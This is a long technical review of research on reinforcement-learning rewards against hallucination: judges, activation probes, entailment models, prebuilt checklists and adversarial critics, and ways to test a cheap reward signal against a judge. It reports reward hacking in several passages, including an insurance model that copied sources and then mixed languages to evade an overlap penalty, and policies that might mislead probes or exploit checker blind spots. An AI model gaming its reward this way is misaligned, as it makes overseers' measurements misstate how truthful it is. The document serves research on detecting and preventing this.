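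None of these experiments measures how often the judge flags a correct long answer. A single judgement can still become less reliable as the response grows, because there is more text in which the judge could wrongly find a contradiction. Even a perfect judge would put some pressure on the model to write short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 10 claims is entirely correct about 60% of the time, and one with 50 claims about 8% of the time.

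Ignoring missing evidence lets many fabrications pass. Song and colleagues found contradicting evidence for only one in sixteen unsupported claims. The untrained Qwen3-8B wrote about 21 incorrect claims per biography. If contradicting evidence were equally rare for those claims, and independent from one claim to the next, such a biography would get full marks about a quarter of the time, since (15/16)^21 ≈ 0.26. The retrieved text is also limited to eight passages of 512 tokens each, which can't cover every claim in a long answer.

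Despite this leniency, the trained model made far fewer unsupported claims, as measured by a separate judge that checked each claim individually. This is probably because the model can't predict which of its guesses the documents will contradict, so training reduces guesses of every kind.

### Trusting some verdicts more than others

Another way to deal with a noisy judge is to keep the separate verdicts and give less weight to the doubtful ones. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions that come with Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o splits the policy's reasoning into facts and marks the words that express each one. A small classifier then scores how well the passages support each fact, from −1 (contradicted) to +1 (supported).

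To estimate whether a verdict is reliable, the program deletes the sentence most similar to the fact from the passages and scores the fact again. If the score changes a lot, the verdict depended on that sentence. If it hardly changes, the classifier may have been relying on something other than the evidence. With Δ for the size of the change, the weight of the verdict is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ − 0.16) / 0.2)).

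The weight then determines how far the verdict r can alter the advantage A of the words concerned:

new advantage = (1 − w) · A + w · r · |A|.

Suppose a response has an advantage of +1 because its final answer is correct, but its reasoning dates the Skarvholm lighthouse to 1936. The classifier scores this date −0.8. If deleting the sentence about 1938 changes the score to 0, then Δ = 0.8 and w = 0.96, and the advantage for the date becomes −0.73. Training then makes the false date less probable while still reinforcing the rest of the response. If the deletion only changes the score to −0.75, then w = 0.37 and the advantage for the date stays positive, at +0.34.

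Xie and colleagues checked the weighting against human labels before training. For three classifiers, verdicts that depended more on the key sentence were more often correct. The gain in training was small. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 25.4 on four hallucination tests with the weights and 24.4 when every verdict had full weight. Applying each verdict to the whole sentence instead of the exact words also lowered the score by about one point.

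The comparison with other methods is harder to interpret. FARCA also scored 63.2% on a set of mathematics problems, ten points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning with the same training data. Better supervision of facts from Wikipedia is unlikely to have caused such a large gain in mathematics, so the runs may have differed in other ways too.

The weights also have a built-in weakness. When two sentences support the same fact, deleting one may leave the score unchanged, so a well-supported fact can get a low weight. Claims that the evidence doesn't address also get a low weight, which protects invented claims as much as true ones such as the statement about Torvask's rowing.

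### When the judge has the answer

Much of this noise disappears when the judge has a gold answer to compare with the response. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge and gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, its average reward for answering is 2p − 1. This is higher than the reward for "I don't know" when p is above one half, compared with two thirds in KnowRL.

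Training Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt, cut its share of wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its share of correct ones from 48.8% to 56.6%. Training it instead with a reward that treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer gave slightly more correct answers (60.3%) but about twice as many wrong ones (39.5%), and the model almost stopped answering "I don't know".

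This follows from how the algorithm compares rollouts. If one rollout is wrong and another says "I don't know", the simpler reward gives both −1, so training favors neither. TruthRL's reward gives "I don't know" the higher advantage. But if a third rollout is correct, it scores above "I don't know", and the policy learns to attempt that question. Wei and colleagues observed both effects during training.

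The reward for "I don't know" sets the level of confidence at which answering pays. With a reward a, the threshold is p = (1 + a)/2, and the results followed it closely:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer if p is above | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. Moving from 0 to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points, but it also reduced correct answers by 6.1 points. A medical service might accept this second tradeoff, but most quiz players would not.

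The results also depend little on the judge. When Wei and colleagues regraded the answers with three large models from different developers, the share of wrong answers was between 18.2% and 20.2%.

A judge can be fooled even when it has the gold answer. FAITH's reward model learned from labels that counted a response as correct if it contained the gold answer, or if the gold answer contained it. Under that rule, a long response that names five candidates passes if one of them is right. A language model that reads the whole response can catch this, but a weak one may accept a long wrong answer because the right name appears in it.

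The main limitation of these rewards is that they need questions with a single correct answer, and what a policy learns from them may not carry over to longer texts. KnowRL and FAITH both trained on short questions. On the biographies in the common benchmark, KnowRL's answers were longer and less precise than the untrained model's, and FAITH's were only a few words long.

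## What cheaper signals can take the judge's place in training?

Having a judge check every claim in every rollout is expensive, so several groups have trained models with a cheaper signal or built checkers that could provide one. Each design omits part of what the judge does. Goodfire's method, from February 2026, omits the most, because it computes the reward during training without searching the web or using a large model.

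### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the text from these numbers. In its simplest form it computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights, b a learned constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is an estimated probability, for example that a claim is false. Prasad and colleagues use slightly larger probes that combine the activations of many tokens, but these are still tiny compared with the model they read, Google's open model Gemma 3 12B.

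The method assumes that the model has information about its own mistakes but doesn't use that information when it writes. A model that gives the wrong year for a lighthouse may process that year differently from a year it has seen many times. If so, a probe can learn from examples to recognize the difference.

Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the examples. Gemma answered about 21,000 questions four times each, and Gemini extracted about 65 claims from each answer and checked each claim twice with web search. A claim counted as undecided if the two checks disagreed. Of the claims, 65.5% were supported, 22.9% unsupported and 11.6% undecided. Gemma then reconsidered each unsupported claim and could stand by it, retract it or correct it. Gemini graded the retractions and corrections.

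Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on these labels. Two form a monitor. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates whether the claim is false. The remaining two provide the reward, one for corrections and one for retractions. If the monitor flags the lighthouse's opening date in the Torvask biography, the policy might write "actually, it opened in 1938", and the correction probe would estimate the probability that this fixes the error. If the policy instead wrote "I'm not sure when it opened", the retraction probe would estimate the probability that this withdraws the right claim.

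Retracting is much easier than correcting. Before training, 69.4% of Gemma's retractions were successful, but only 14.7% of its corrections were. A policy rewarded equally for both would soon retract everything, so Prasad and colleagues multiply the retraction score by 0.65. A retraction that scores 0.9 then gets a reward of 0.585, and a correction is rewarded more only if its probability of success is higher than that. They also adjust a penalty during training to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40.

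### Why the probes read a frozen copy

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text, so the policy can affect its reward only through the words it writes. If the probes read the policy's own activations, training could change those activations until the probes scored them as truthful, even though the text was as wrong as before.

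The policy could still find words that mislead the probe. To make this harder, the frozen Gemma also acts as a simple judge of form, checking that the passage is readable, does what it claims to do, and names the specific error. An unreadable passage gets a reward of −0.2, and one that fails either of the other checks gets 0. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to correct errors was easier for the policy than evading the probes, but they accept that longer training could change this.

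The frozen copy is no longer needed after training. Success rates hardly changed when the reward probes used the trained policy's activations, instead of the frozen copy's, to choose the best of 32 attempts. A company could therefore run the system without keeping a second 12-billion-parameter model in memory.

### Where the 58% comes from

The headline result is that the trained system hallucinates 58% less than the original Gemma. That figure applies to the policy together with the monitor, which interrupts the policy as it writes. At each flagged claim the policy makes 32 attempts at a correction or retraction, the probes choose one, and the system inserts it into the answer. The policy then continues from there. The published results for 999 test questions allow the reduction to be broken down:

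| System | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction so far |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained policy with corrections inserted in the text | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, minus the claims that the corrections resolve | 7.4 | 58% |

The policy itself accounts for 10 percentage points. Another 35 come from a side effect of inserting corrections, which is that the policy makes fewer errors in the text it writes after one. Prasad and colleagues suspect that the corrections prompt the model to be more careful, but haven't established the mechanism. Writing less isn't the main reason, since the number of claims per answer falls only from 63.6 to 59.1.

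The last 13 points come from resolving errors. The monitor catches about 5.4 of the remaining 9.6 unsupported claims, and the policy corrects or retracts 3.1 of those. It also changes or withdraws 0.9 true claims that the monitor flagged by mistake, which leaves 9.6 − 3.1 + 0.9 = 7.4.

The 32 attempts contribute little to the total reduction, which is still about 57% by the same calculation with a single attempt per flagged claim. The monitor contributes far more. When it interrupts the original Gemma, without reinforcement learning, the reduction is about 31%, so training with the probes as the reward adds roughly 25 points. Training Gemma to imitate the graded corrections and retractions, also without reinforcement learning, gave a 39% reduction in a single run.

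The 10% is the relevant figure for a developer who wants a model that hallucinates less without a monitor. Meta's reward cut the share of unsupported claims by about two fifths with no monitor. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, questions and judges, and Goodfire trained its policy only on short corrections, not whole answers. It still shows how much of the 58% depends on the surrounding system.

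The 10% came with little loss in other abilities. The policy made as many claims as before, and Gemini picked its answers over the original model's in 50.9% of comparisons. Scores fell by more than a point on only one of ten general benchmarks, MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (from 69.2 to 67.2).

### What the reader of a corrected answer gets

The monitor interrupts an answer about six times on average. The original error stays in the text, followed by a phrase such as "actually, let me check that" and the correction or retraction. This is more honest than leaving the error uncorrected, but a reader might prefer an answer without the error.

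The trained policy, with 32 attempts, also changed or withdrew every true claim that the monitor wrongly flagged, whereas the original Gemma kept roughly a third of them. This is because keeping a claim earns no reward. The harm is limited as long as the monitor is precise, and about 85% of its flags were correct. With a less precise monitor, the same policy would withdraw many more true statements.

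In about 3% of answers, the corrections disrupted the text. In one answer, about the real Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy first corrected a detail about a government raid, then said it knew of no such case. It then kept describing the case and retracting each description. Prasad and colleagues expect a stronger model, trained with corrections inserted into its text, to avoid this.

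### Gemma's grades against Gemma's activations

Gemma could also have graded the corrections in words, without probes. Prasad and colleagues compared the two approaches on the untrained model. For each flagged claim, Gemma wrote up to 256 corrections or retractions. Either the probes or Gemma itself, grading from 1 to 10, then chose the best one.

With one attempt, 17% of the detected hallucinations were resolved. Choosing among 256 attempts raised this to 22% with Gemma's grades and 34% with the probes. The paper describes the gap as nearly 15 percentage points, although its detailed results give 12.6. Both methods chose from the same attempts, so the activations contained information about quality that was missing from Gemma's grades.

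In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's grades as the reward to train a policy, and the policy hallucinated more than before. They attribute this to Gemma being poor at telling good corrections from bad ones. Because of the cost, they did not repeat the experiment with the final method, so other differences between the versions may have contributed.

Neither result shows that probes can match a good judge, because Gemma is a small model and graded without web search. A fairer comparison would be against Gemini with search, which the probes were built to imitate, but Prasad and colleagues did not train a policy with Gemini's verdicts as the reward. The probes cost far less to run, but how much quality they lose is unknown.

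### Gemini on both sides

Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final system, with the same instructions and search tool. This makes the evaluation partly circular. Suppose Gemini tends to reject true claims that are hard to find online, such as the one about Torvask's rowing. The probes learn to flag such claims, the policy learns to retract them, and Gemini then counts each retraction as a resolved hallucination. The measured hallucination rate falls even though the answer has lost a true statement.

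Gemini also seems to grade vague replacements generously. In one of the paper's randomly chosen examples, the policy had cited a nonexistent study by "Weinberg et al. (2010)". It replaced the citation with a remark that numerous studies had explored the subject, and Gemini graded this as fixed. In another, the policy replaced an invented traffic accident on a named highway with a general list of causes of blood loss, and Gemini graded that as fixed too. The new statements are true, but they are much less informative than a real citation or case would be.

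Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are consistent partly by construction. To address this, they manually checked more than 500 randomly chosen examples during the project. For each, they repeated the web search independently, checked that Gemini had extracted a sensible claim, and assessed whether its label fitted the context.

These checks make it unlikely that the labels are mostly wrong. The 500 examples would also be enough to estimate an error rate. If one label in ten were wrong, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points either way. But the paper doesn't report how often the checkers disagreed with Gemini. The examples are also split between verifying claims and grading corrections, so there are fewer than 500 for each task.

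Even a low overall error rate would not fully answer the objection. The 58% reduction comes from comparing two systems, so it is biased if Gemini's mistakes favour one more than the other. Training can cause this bias because it rewards the policy for text that Gemini misjudges in its favour. To rule out this bias, people would have to grade answers from both systems without knowing which was which, or a judge that had no part in the training would have to find a similar reduction.

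### A checklist prepared in advance

Li and colleagues at Baidu still search for evidence, but they do it before training begins. For each training question, the original model writes eight answers. A program extracts the claims from these answers, retrieves ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, and has a language model label the claim as supported, refuted or undecided. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist for that question.

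During training, a language model compares each rollout with the checklist and marks every item as consistent, contradictory or missing. With C, X and M for the three counts, the rewards are

recall = C / (C + M + X) and precision = C / (C + X).

Suppose the original model gave the correct opening date for the Skarvholm lighthouse in one of its eight answers. The checklist for Elin Torvask might then have six items: her profession, birthplace and year of birth, her design of the lighthouse, its opening in 1938, and a teaching post. The biography agrees with four of these, contradicts the opening date and omits the teaching post. Its recall is 4/6 = 0.67 and its precision is 4/5 = 0.80. Another rollout that gives 1938 would score higher on both, so training makes the model more likely to state facts it already gets right some of the time.

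This design handles short answers and filler better than a plain count of supported claims. The single sentence "Elin Torvask was a Norwegian engineer" has perfect precision, but its recall is 1/6. The remark about the geography of Norway gets no credit because it isn't on the list.

The checklist can't judge claims that it doesn't contain, so an invented award wouldn't lower the policy's reward. Li and colleagues therefore also use their small scoring model, which they trained on the original model's supported and refuted claims. The reward averages this model's scores over all claims, so true filler can still raise it. They rely on a length penalty and a general reward for quality to discourage padding.

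The small model's training data omits claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts, so its scores for such claims are extrapolations. The checklist also works only for the questions it was built for, and a new set of questions needs a new round of sampling and checking.

Li and colleagues tested the trained models with methods that do search for evidence, including FActScore and VeriScore. Their evaluation is therefore less circular than Goodfire's, although the checklist and FActScore both rely on Wikipedia. On models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, their method gave the best balance of precision and recall, whereas rewards based on FActScore consistently raised precision but lowered recall.

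### Entailment models, and how a policy exploits one

When the task starts from a document, a model much smaller than the judge can check the response against it. An *entailment model* receives two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first. Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) does this for source documents and their summaries. It doesn't search, write explanations or count claims.

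The clearest account of what happens when such a model supplies the reward comes from Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*. They trained language models for Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and had to revise the reward three times:

| Reward | What the policy did |
|---|---|
| HHEM score | Copied the source word for word |
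| + penalty for overlap with the source | Mixed Chinese and English, which hid the copying from the overlap check |
| + penalty for mixing languages | Repeated the same sentence patterns |
| + penalty for repetition | Final version |

HHEM correctly gave copied sentences full marks, because a copied sentence follows from its source. A perfect entailment model would have done the same, so more accurate checking would not have helped. The problem was using entailment as the whole reward, when users also want an answer in fresh, readable language.

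The 32-billion-parameter model had a hallucination rate of 0.6%, compared with 2.8% for the general model it started from, and its average score on general benchmarks fell by only half a point. But HHEM was used both in training and to measure the hallucination rate, so a model that had learned to score well on HHEM would have a low measured rate whether or not it had become more faithful.

Better evidence comes from a double-blind comparison on real customer queries, which used a larger model from the same project. Zhu and colleagues report that 92.5% of the larger model's answers were factual, compared with 89.6% for a general model with the same final business training. This modest gain reflects the whole training programme, which included insurance data and a language model as a second judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate HHEM's contribution.

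### Small models trained to check claims

A small checker can also judge each claim separately and explain its verdicts. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, to imitate a 30-billion-parameter model. They trained it first on the larger model's written reasoning, then on pairs in which the larger model had been right about a fact and the small one wrong.

On LLM-AggreFact, which tests how well models check claims against supplied documents, its balanced accuracy rose from 56.3% before training to 71.3% after the first stage and 73.6% after the second. That is close to the larger model's 76.3% and GPT-4o's 75.9%.

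A short calculation shows how much a loss of two or three points matters for a reward. Let a be the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and b the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. For a text whose true precision is x, the checker reports on average

ax + (1 − b)(1 − x) = (1 − b) + (a + b − 1)x.

A real difference in precision between two rollouts is therefore multiplied by a + b − 1, which is twice the checker's balanced accuracy minus 1. This factor is 0.47 for the small checker and 0.52 for GPT-4o. On average, the small checker measures a ten-point difference as 4.7 points and GPT-4o measures it as 5.2, so the small checker retains about nine tenths as much of the difference as GPT-4o does.

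The calculation assumes that both checkers' error rates stay the same across rollouts, but training tends to break this assumption. If a checker accepts false claims more often when they are written in a certain style, the policy can learn that style. Small checkers may be especially vulnerable because they depend more on having seen similar text. When Ye and colleagues left out the training data derived from LLM-AggreFact, the small model's accuracy on that benchmark after the first stage was 62.1% instead of 71.3%.

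Results for other small checkers also vary with the test. FactCG, an entailment classifier with 0.4 billion parameters, scored 75.6% on LLM-AggreFact, ahead of the small Qwen model. But on a second benchmark of news and dialogue summaries, it scored 67.0%, below the Qwen model's 72.6%. Part of the gap may come from using a fixed threshold of 0.5 to turn FactCG's scores into verdicts. A reward could use the scores directly, without a threshold.

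Ye and colleagues did not use their checker as a reward. For open questions, it would also need a source of documents, so the developer would still have to pay for searches or keep a local collection.

### Decision models

Decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, are cheaper than general-purpose judges and need no training by the user. Liu and colleagues compared five of them with gpt-6-sol on 9,852 samples covering five types of hallucination. The table gives balanced accuracy:

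| The response… | Best decision model | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| contradicts known facts | 78.9% (Perplexity Decider) | 81.6% |
| contains fabricated or unverifiable claims | 82.7% (gpt-6-luna) | 82.0% |
| conflicts with the source or goes beyond it | 82.7% (Perplexity Decider) | 82.7% |
| contradicts itself | 73.3% (Perplexity Decider) | 77.1% |
| violates the instructions | 71.1% (Perplexity Decider) | 78.9% |

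The decision models cost between 0.5% and 10% as much as gpt-6-sol and answered in about 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, compared with 1.6 to 2.6 for gpt-6-sol. On the three types of error that concern facts, the best decision model is nearly as accurate as gpt-6-sol. No single model is best on every type, since gpt-6-luna leads on fabrications but reaches only 64.0% on conflicts with a source.

For the first two types, the models had to rely on memory because they received no evidence. Using such verdicts as a reward would teach the policy to make claims the decision model judges true, including false ones. The verdicts also apply to a whole response or document, so they can't show which of two flawed biographies has fewer errors.

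The probabilities might help with this. Four rollouts that all get the verdict "no hallucination" would receive equal rewards, but probabilities of 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95 would rank them. That ranking may not be worth learning, because Liu and colleagues found that confidence only moderately separated correct verdicts from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

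The models' overconfidence depended more on the dataset than on the model, so a developer who adjusts the probabilities to fit one kind of text can't assume that they will fit another. gpt-6-sol was more overconfident than most of the decision models, with a stated confidence of at least 90% on 69% of its errors.

A cheap model could decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a costly judge. Prasad and colleagues suggest this for their probes, and Liu and colleagues tested a similar method with decision models alone. But neither study trained a policy this way. Training would also reward the policy for errors that the cheap model accepts with high confidence, because those never reach the judge.

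### Checking one claim instead of all

The remaining design keeps the costly check but applies it to only one fact per response. In *RLAC* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, a second language model called the critic reads each of the policy's responses and names one fact that it expects to be wrong. A validator then checks that fact. If it is wrong, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Training both models makes the critic better at finding errors as the policy makes fewer.

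A response is free of errors exactly when its worst claim is correct. If R(c) is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, an error-free response is one whose lowest R(c) is 1. If a critic always finds the worst claim, no other claim needs to be checked.

A real critic falls between random guessing and this ideal. If it picked one of the eight claims in the Torvask biography at random, the validator would accept six of the eight possible picks, so the average reward would be 0.75, the same as factual precision. If it always picked the opening date of the lighthouse, the reward would be 0. As the critic improves, the reward changes from a noisy measure of precision into an all-or-nothing reward like Binary RAR's.

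The experiments used biographies of 120 people for training and 50 for testing, with FActScore as the validator. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Training method | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Factual precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| ArmoRM, a general model of answer quality | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| FactTune-FS, which checks every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
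| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

*RLAC* needed 5.7 times fewer checks than FactTune-FS and scored two points higher. That is a small lead on 50 biographies, but RLAC also scored higher with four-sentence biographies and with a smaller model. The count of checks leaves out the compute needed to train and run the critic. FActScore was both the validator and the final measure, so the evaluation is circular in the same way as Goodfire's.

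ArmoRM is the cheapest option in the table because it gives each response a single score for general quality and checks no facts. It reduced the number of wrong facts by only a quarter, whereas the two methods that checked facts against Wikipedia reduced it by more than two thirds.

RLAC handles one kind of self-hallucination well. If the critic objects to a claim that the biography never made, the validator rejects the objection, so the critic gets no reward and the policy isn't penalized. Mistakes by the validator are more dangerous, because the critic is rewarded whenever the validator rejects a claim, even a true one. The critic can therefore learn to pick true claims that the evidence doesn't cover. In the Torvask biography, it would get the same reward for picking the rowing claim as for picking the lighthouse date. With a judge that checks every claim, this false alarm would lower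 the score by one claim in eight, but under RLAC the policy would lose its entire reward.

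## How is a cheaper signal checked against the judge before training?

Before using a cheap signal as the reward, a developer can test it against the judge on a sample of responses, and about 2,000 are often enough. The test goes like this:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the policy, before any training.
2. Score every response with the cheap signal and with the judge.
3. Ask people to label some of the same responses without seeing either score.
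4. Decide how well the signal must do before looking at any results.
5. Use prompts that played no part in building the signal.

Each step has a precedent, but the combination is an inference, not an established protocol. Before reinforcement learning began, Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire compared their probes with Gemini's labels on responses from the model they were about to train. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked a cheap judge against a more expensive one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite computed the reward for a model that searches the web to answer questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs five times as much, graded the finished model. The two judges agreed on 97.62% of 1,176 short answers. The researchers also read 100 of the more expensive judge's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. Both judges were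 given the correct answer, so their task was much easier than finding the errors in a biography.

Researchers commonly set a pass mark in advance in medical trials but rarely do so in reward design. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) set one for a related purpose in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, where they tested whether a language model can write false statements as convincingly as an expert.

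Testing a signal on new prompts matters because it can be accurate on familiar data and inaccurate elsewhere. Rajendhran and colleagues tried to make a reward that needed very little compute by training a model to output a factuality score directly, without listing claims. The model's accuracy was 75% on its training data, 55% on a validation set and 45% on the test set, so they abandoned the approach.

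### A correlation of 0.95 that teaches the policy nothing

The obvious way to summarize the test is to correlate the judge's error counts with the signal's over all responses. This can be badly misleading. Suppose prompt A asks for a biography of a famous physicist and prompt B for one of Elin Torvask, and the policy writes four responses to each:

| Response | A: judge's count | A: signal's count | B: judge's count | B: signal's count |
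|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 11 | 13 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 13 | 14 |
| Fourth | 4 | 2 | 14 | 12 |

Across all eight responses the correlation is 0.95, because the signal correctly assigns far more errors to the Torvask biographies. Within each prompt the correlation is zero. Of the six possible pairs of responses to prompt A, the signal orders three correctly and three incorrectly, as random guessing would on average.

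If the reward is minus the signal's count, GRPO gives the four responses to prompt A advantages of −0.5, +1.5, −1.5 and +0.5. Training would then make the response with four errors more probable and the one with one error less probable. Prompt B gives the same four advantages, since subtracting the mean removes the ten extra errors. The good and bad adjustments cancel out, so the policy learns nothing about avoiding errors.

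How far the pooled figure misleads depends on how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts. Let b be that share and r_w the correlation within prompts. If the signal and the judge agree perfectly on each prompt's average and their scores are equally spread out, the pooled correlation is

r = b + (1 − b) · r_w.

In the example, b = 0.95 and r_w = 0. Adding very easy and very hard prompts to the test raises b, which makes a signal that only separates easy prompts from hard ones look better. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores before correlating them avoids this problem, as does reporting the share of same-prompt pairs that the signal ranks in the same order as the judge.

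*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges order such pairs in machine translation. It compared judges' rankings of up to four translations of the same text with reference rankings, most of them from human experts. Random scores matched the reference order for 40% of pairs, which is below half because a tie also counted as an order. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it for 56% of pairs when it scored each translation separately and for 70% when it saw all the translations together. Judges that scored translations one at a time often gave the top mark to several translations of very different quality.

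Yang and colleagues still scored translations separately when comparing finished systems, because they consider such scores reliable once averaged over many texts. Their figures come from translation, where quality partly depends on style, so a judge of factual errors may do better or worse. But the figures show that even a strong judge can be unreliable on small differences between responses to one prompt. This suggests that a judge used to check a cheaper signal should see all the responses to a prompt at once, at least as a second check.

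Ties are worth counting separately, because the policy learns nothing from a prompt if all the responses to it get the same reward. In an experiment on safety training, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts and began to learn only when the set grew to 1,000. Its explanation is that the policy saw each of the 30 prompts about 80 times, and prompts stopped contributing to training once all their responses scored alike. A developer can estimate this risk before training by counting the groups of responses that the cheap signal scores identically but the judge scores differently.

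### VeriFastScore, response by response and system by system

Rajendhran and colleagues built VeriFastScore, a single-pass checker, by running VeriScore on about 8,900 training responses and teaching a small Llama model to reproduce VeriScore's claim lists and verdicts. VeriFastScore searches once per sentence instead of once per claim and reads all the results together.

This cut the average time per response from 104.4 to 23.0 seconds, and searching takes more than half of the remaining time. The paper reports a 6.6-fold speed-up, but those averages give a 4.5-fold one. The higher figure may be an average of the speed-ups for individual responses, though the paper doesn't explain the difference.

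VeriFastScore's scores for single responses have a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's, but the two often differ on individual claims. VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict and 18% with the opposite verdict, and missed 15%. GPT-4o, given the same task and three worked examples, reached a correlation of only 0.33, so VeriFastScore's training clearly helped.

None of this gives the correlation within prompts. By the formula above, a pooled correlation of 0.80 could mean a within-prompt correlation of 0.60 if half the variation lies between prompts, or zero if four fifths does. The test responses also came from several different models. A signal that detects the weaker models' writing gains some agreement with the judge that it would not gain in training, where all the responses come from one policy.

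The correlation of 0.94 between systems is even less informative about a reward, because it is computed from average scores over 100 prompts, and averaging removes most of the signal's random error. A signal can therefore rank systems well but be nearly useless for comparing two rollouts. Suppose the signal equals the judge's score plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the judge scores one response 0.05 higher than another, the signal ranks the two correctly 59% of the time. If two systems differ by 0.05 on average, the standard deviation of the noise in each system's average over 100 responses is only 0.015, and the signal ranks the systems correctly 99% of the time.

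The paper lists only 11 systems, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.78 to 0.98. The systems also form two widely separated clusters, commercial models and open ones. As with prompts A and B, such clusters produce a high correlation even if the ranking within each is poor.

### Calibration, false rewards and length

The developer first checks whether the signal ranks responses in the same order as the judge, but the size of the differences matters too. A signal is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match actual error rates, so that about 30% of claims with a predicted error probability of 30% are wrong. To test this, the developer sorts the predictions into bands and compares each band with the share of its claims that the judge finds wrong. Calibration is most important when a reward combines several signals. Goodfire's reward, for instance, compares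 the score of a correction with that of a retraction, and if the probe for one were overconfident, the policy would learn to favour that kind of response.

A signal can also agree well with the judge on average and still give high rewards to bad responses, which is the most damaging kind of mistake. A simple way to measure this is to take the responses with a positive advantage and compute the share that the judge rates worse than average for their prompt. For prompt A this share is one half, because the signal gives positive advantages to the responses with two and four errors, and only the one with four is worse than average.

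Such a measure might expose a weakness in VeriFastScore. When the paper's first author checked 401 of its claims by hand, 8.5% of the verdicts were wrong, and about three quarters of those accepted a claim that the evidence didn't support. VeriFastScore also left claims out of its lists for 29% of the responses, and in half of these it listed claims only from the last few sentences. If it supplied the reward, a policy could get a higher reward by putting its doubtful claims at the beginning of a response.

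The untrained policy may rarely produce the responses that will later exploit the signal, so it makes sense to write some by hand and add them to the test: a one-sentence biography, a refusal, a page of true remarks about lighthouses in general, and a copy of the source. Gharsallah and colleagues cite a finding that adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" can raise the scores that some small entailment models give. A signal that scores such responses too highly in the test will probably do the same in training.

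Length needs separate treatment because longer texts contain more claims and usually more errors. If both the judge's count and the signal's rise with length, they will correlate even if the signal knows nothing about facts. The *partial correlation* removes this effect. With J for the judge, S for the signal and L for length, it is

r_JS·L = (r_JS − r_JL · r_SL) / √((1 − r_JL²)(1 − r_SL²)).

Suppose the signal correlates with the judge's scores at 0.60, the judge's scores with response length at 0.80, and the signal with length at 0.75. Since 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, the partial correlation between the signal and the judge's scores, controlling for length, is zero. Word count alone would predict the judge's scores better than the signal does. The same calculation can be done with the number of claims in place of length. Factual precision, the share of claims that are correct, is less affected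 by length than a raw error count, but it can still depend on the number of claims because that is its denominator.

Amatya and colleagues ran a related check on five published methods after training. They used each method's reward to score the responses of all the trained models, adjusting for length. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's responses higher than those of FLAME's own model. Meta's reward gave its own model the highest score, but only because the other models' responses failed its format check. Developers who looked only at whether the reward went up would have mistaken better formatting for better factuality.

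### Agreement with a judge that is wrong

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on 85% of claims and a cheaper signal agrees with it on 90%. The signal's accuracy could be anywhere from 75%, if the judge is right whenever the two disagree, to 95%, if the signal is right whenever they disagree.

Choosing the signal that agrees most with the judge can mean choosing a less accurate one. If the judge is right on 85% of claims, a perfect signal would agree with it on only 85% and would rank below an exact copy of the judge, which would repeat all its mistakes. VeriFastScore and Goodfire's probes learned from their judges' labels, so their agreement with those judges probably includes some copied mistakes.

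Human labels can distinguish the copy from the better signal if they cover the right cases. The cases where the signal and the judge disagree are a natural place to start. In Wan, Wang and colleagues' work, the more expensive judge was wrong in 13 of 28 such disagreements. People also need to label a random sample of the cases where the two agree, because reviewing disagreements can't reveal the errors that the signal and the judge share.

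The labels also need checking. Gharsallah and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, TRUE, whose makers re-examined 80 examples that their three best metrics had all apparently got wrong. The human label was wrong in 35 of them.

### Testing the judge with planted errors

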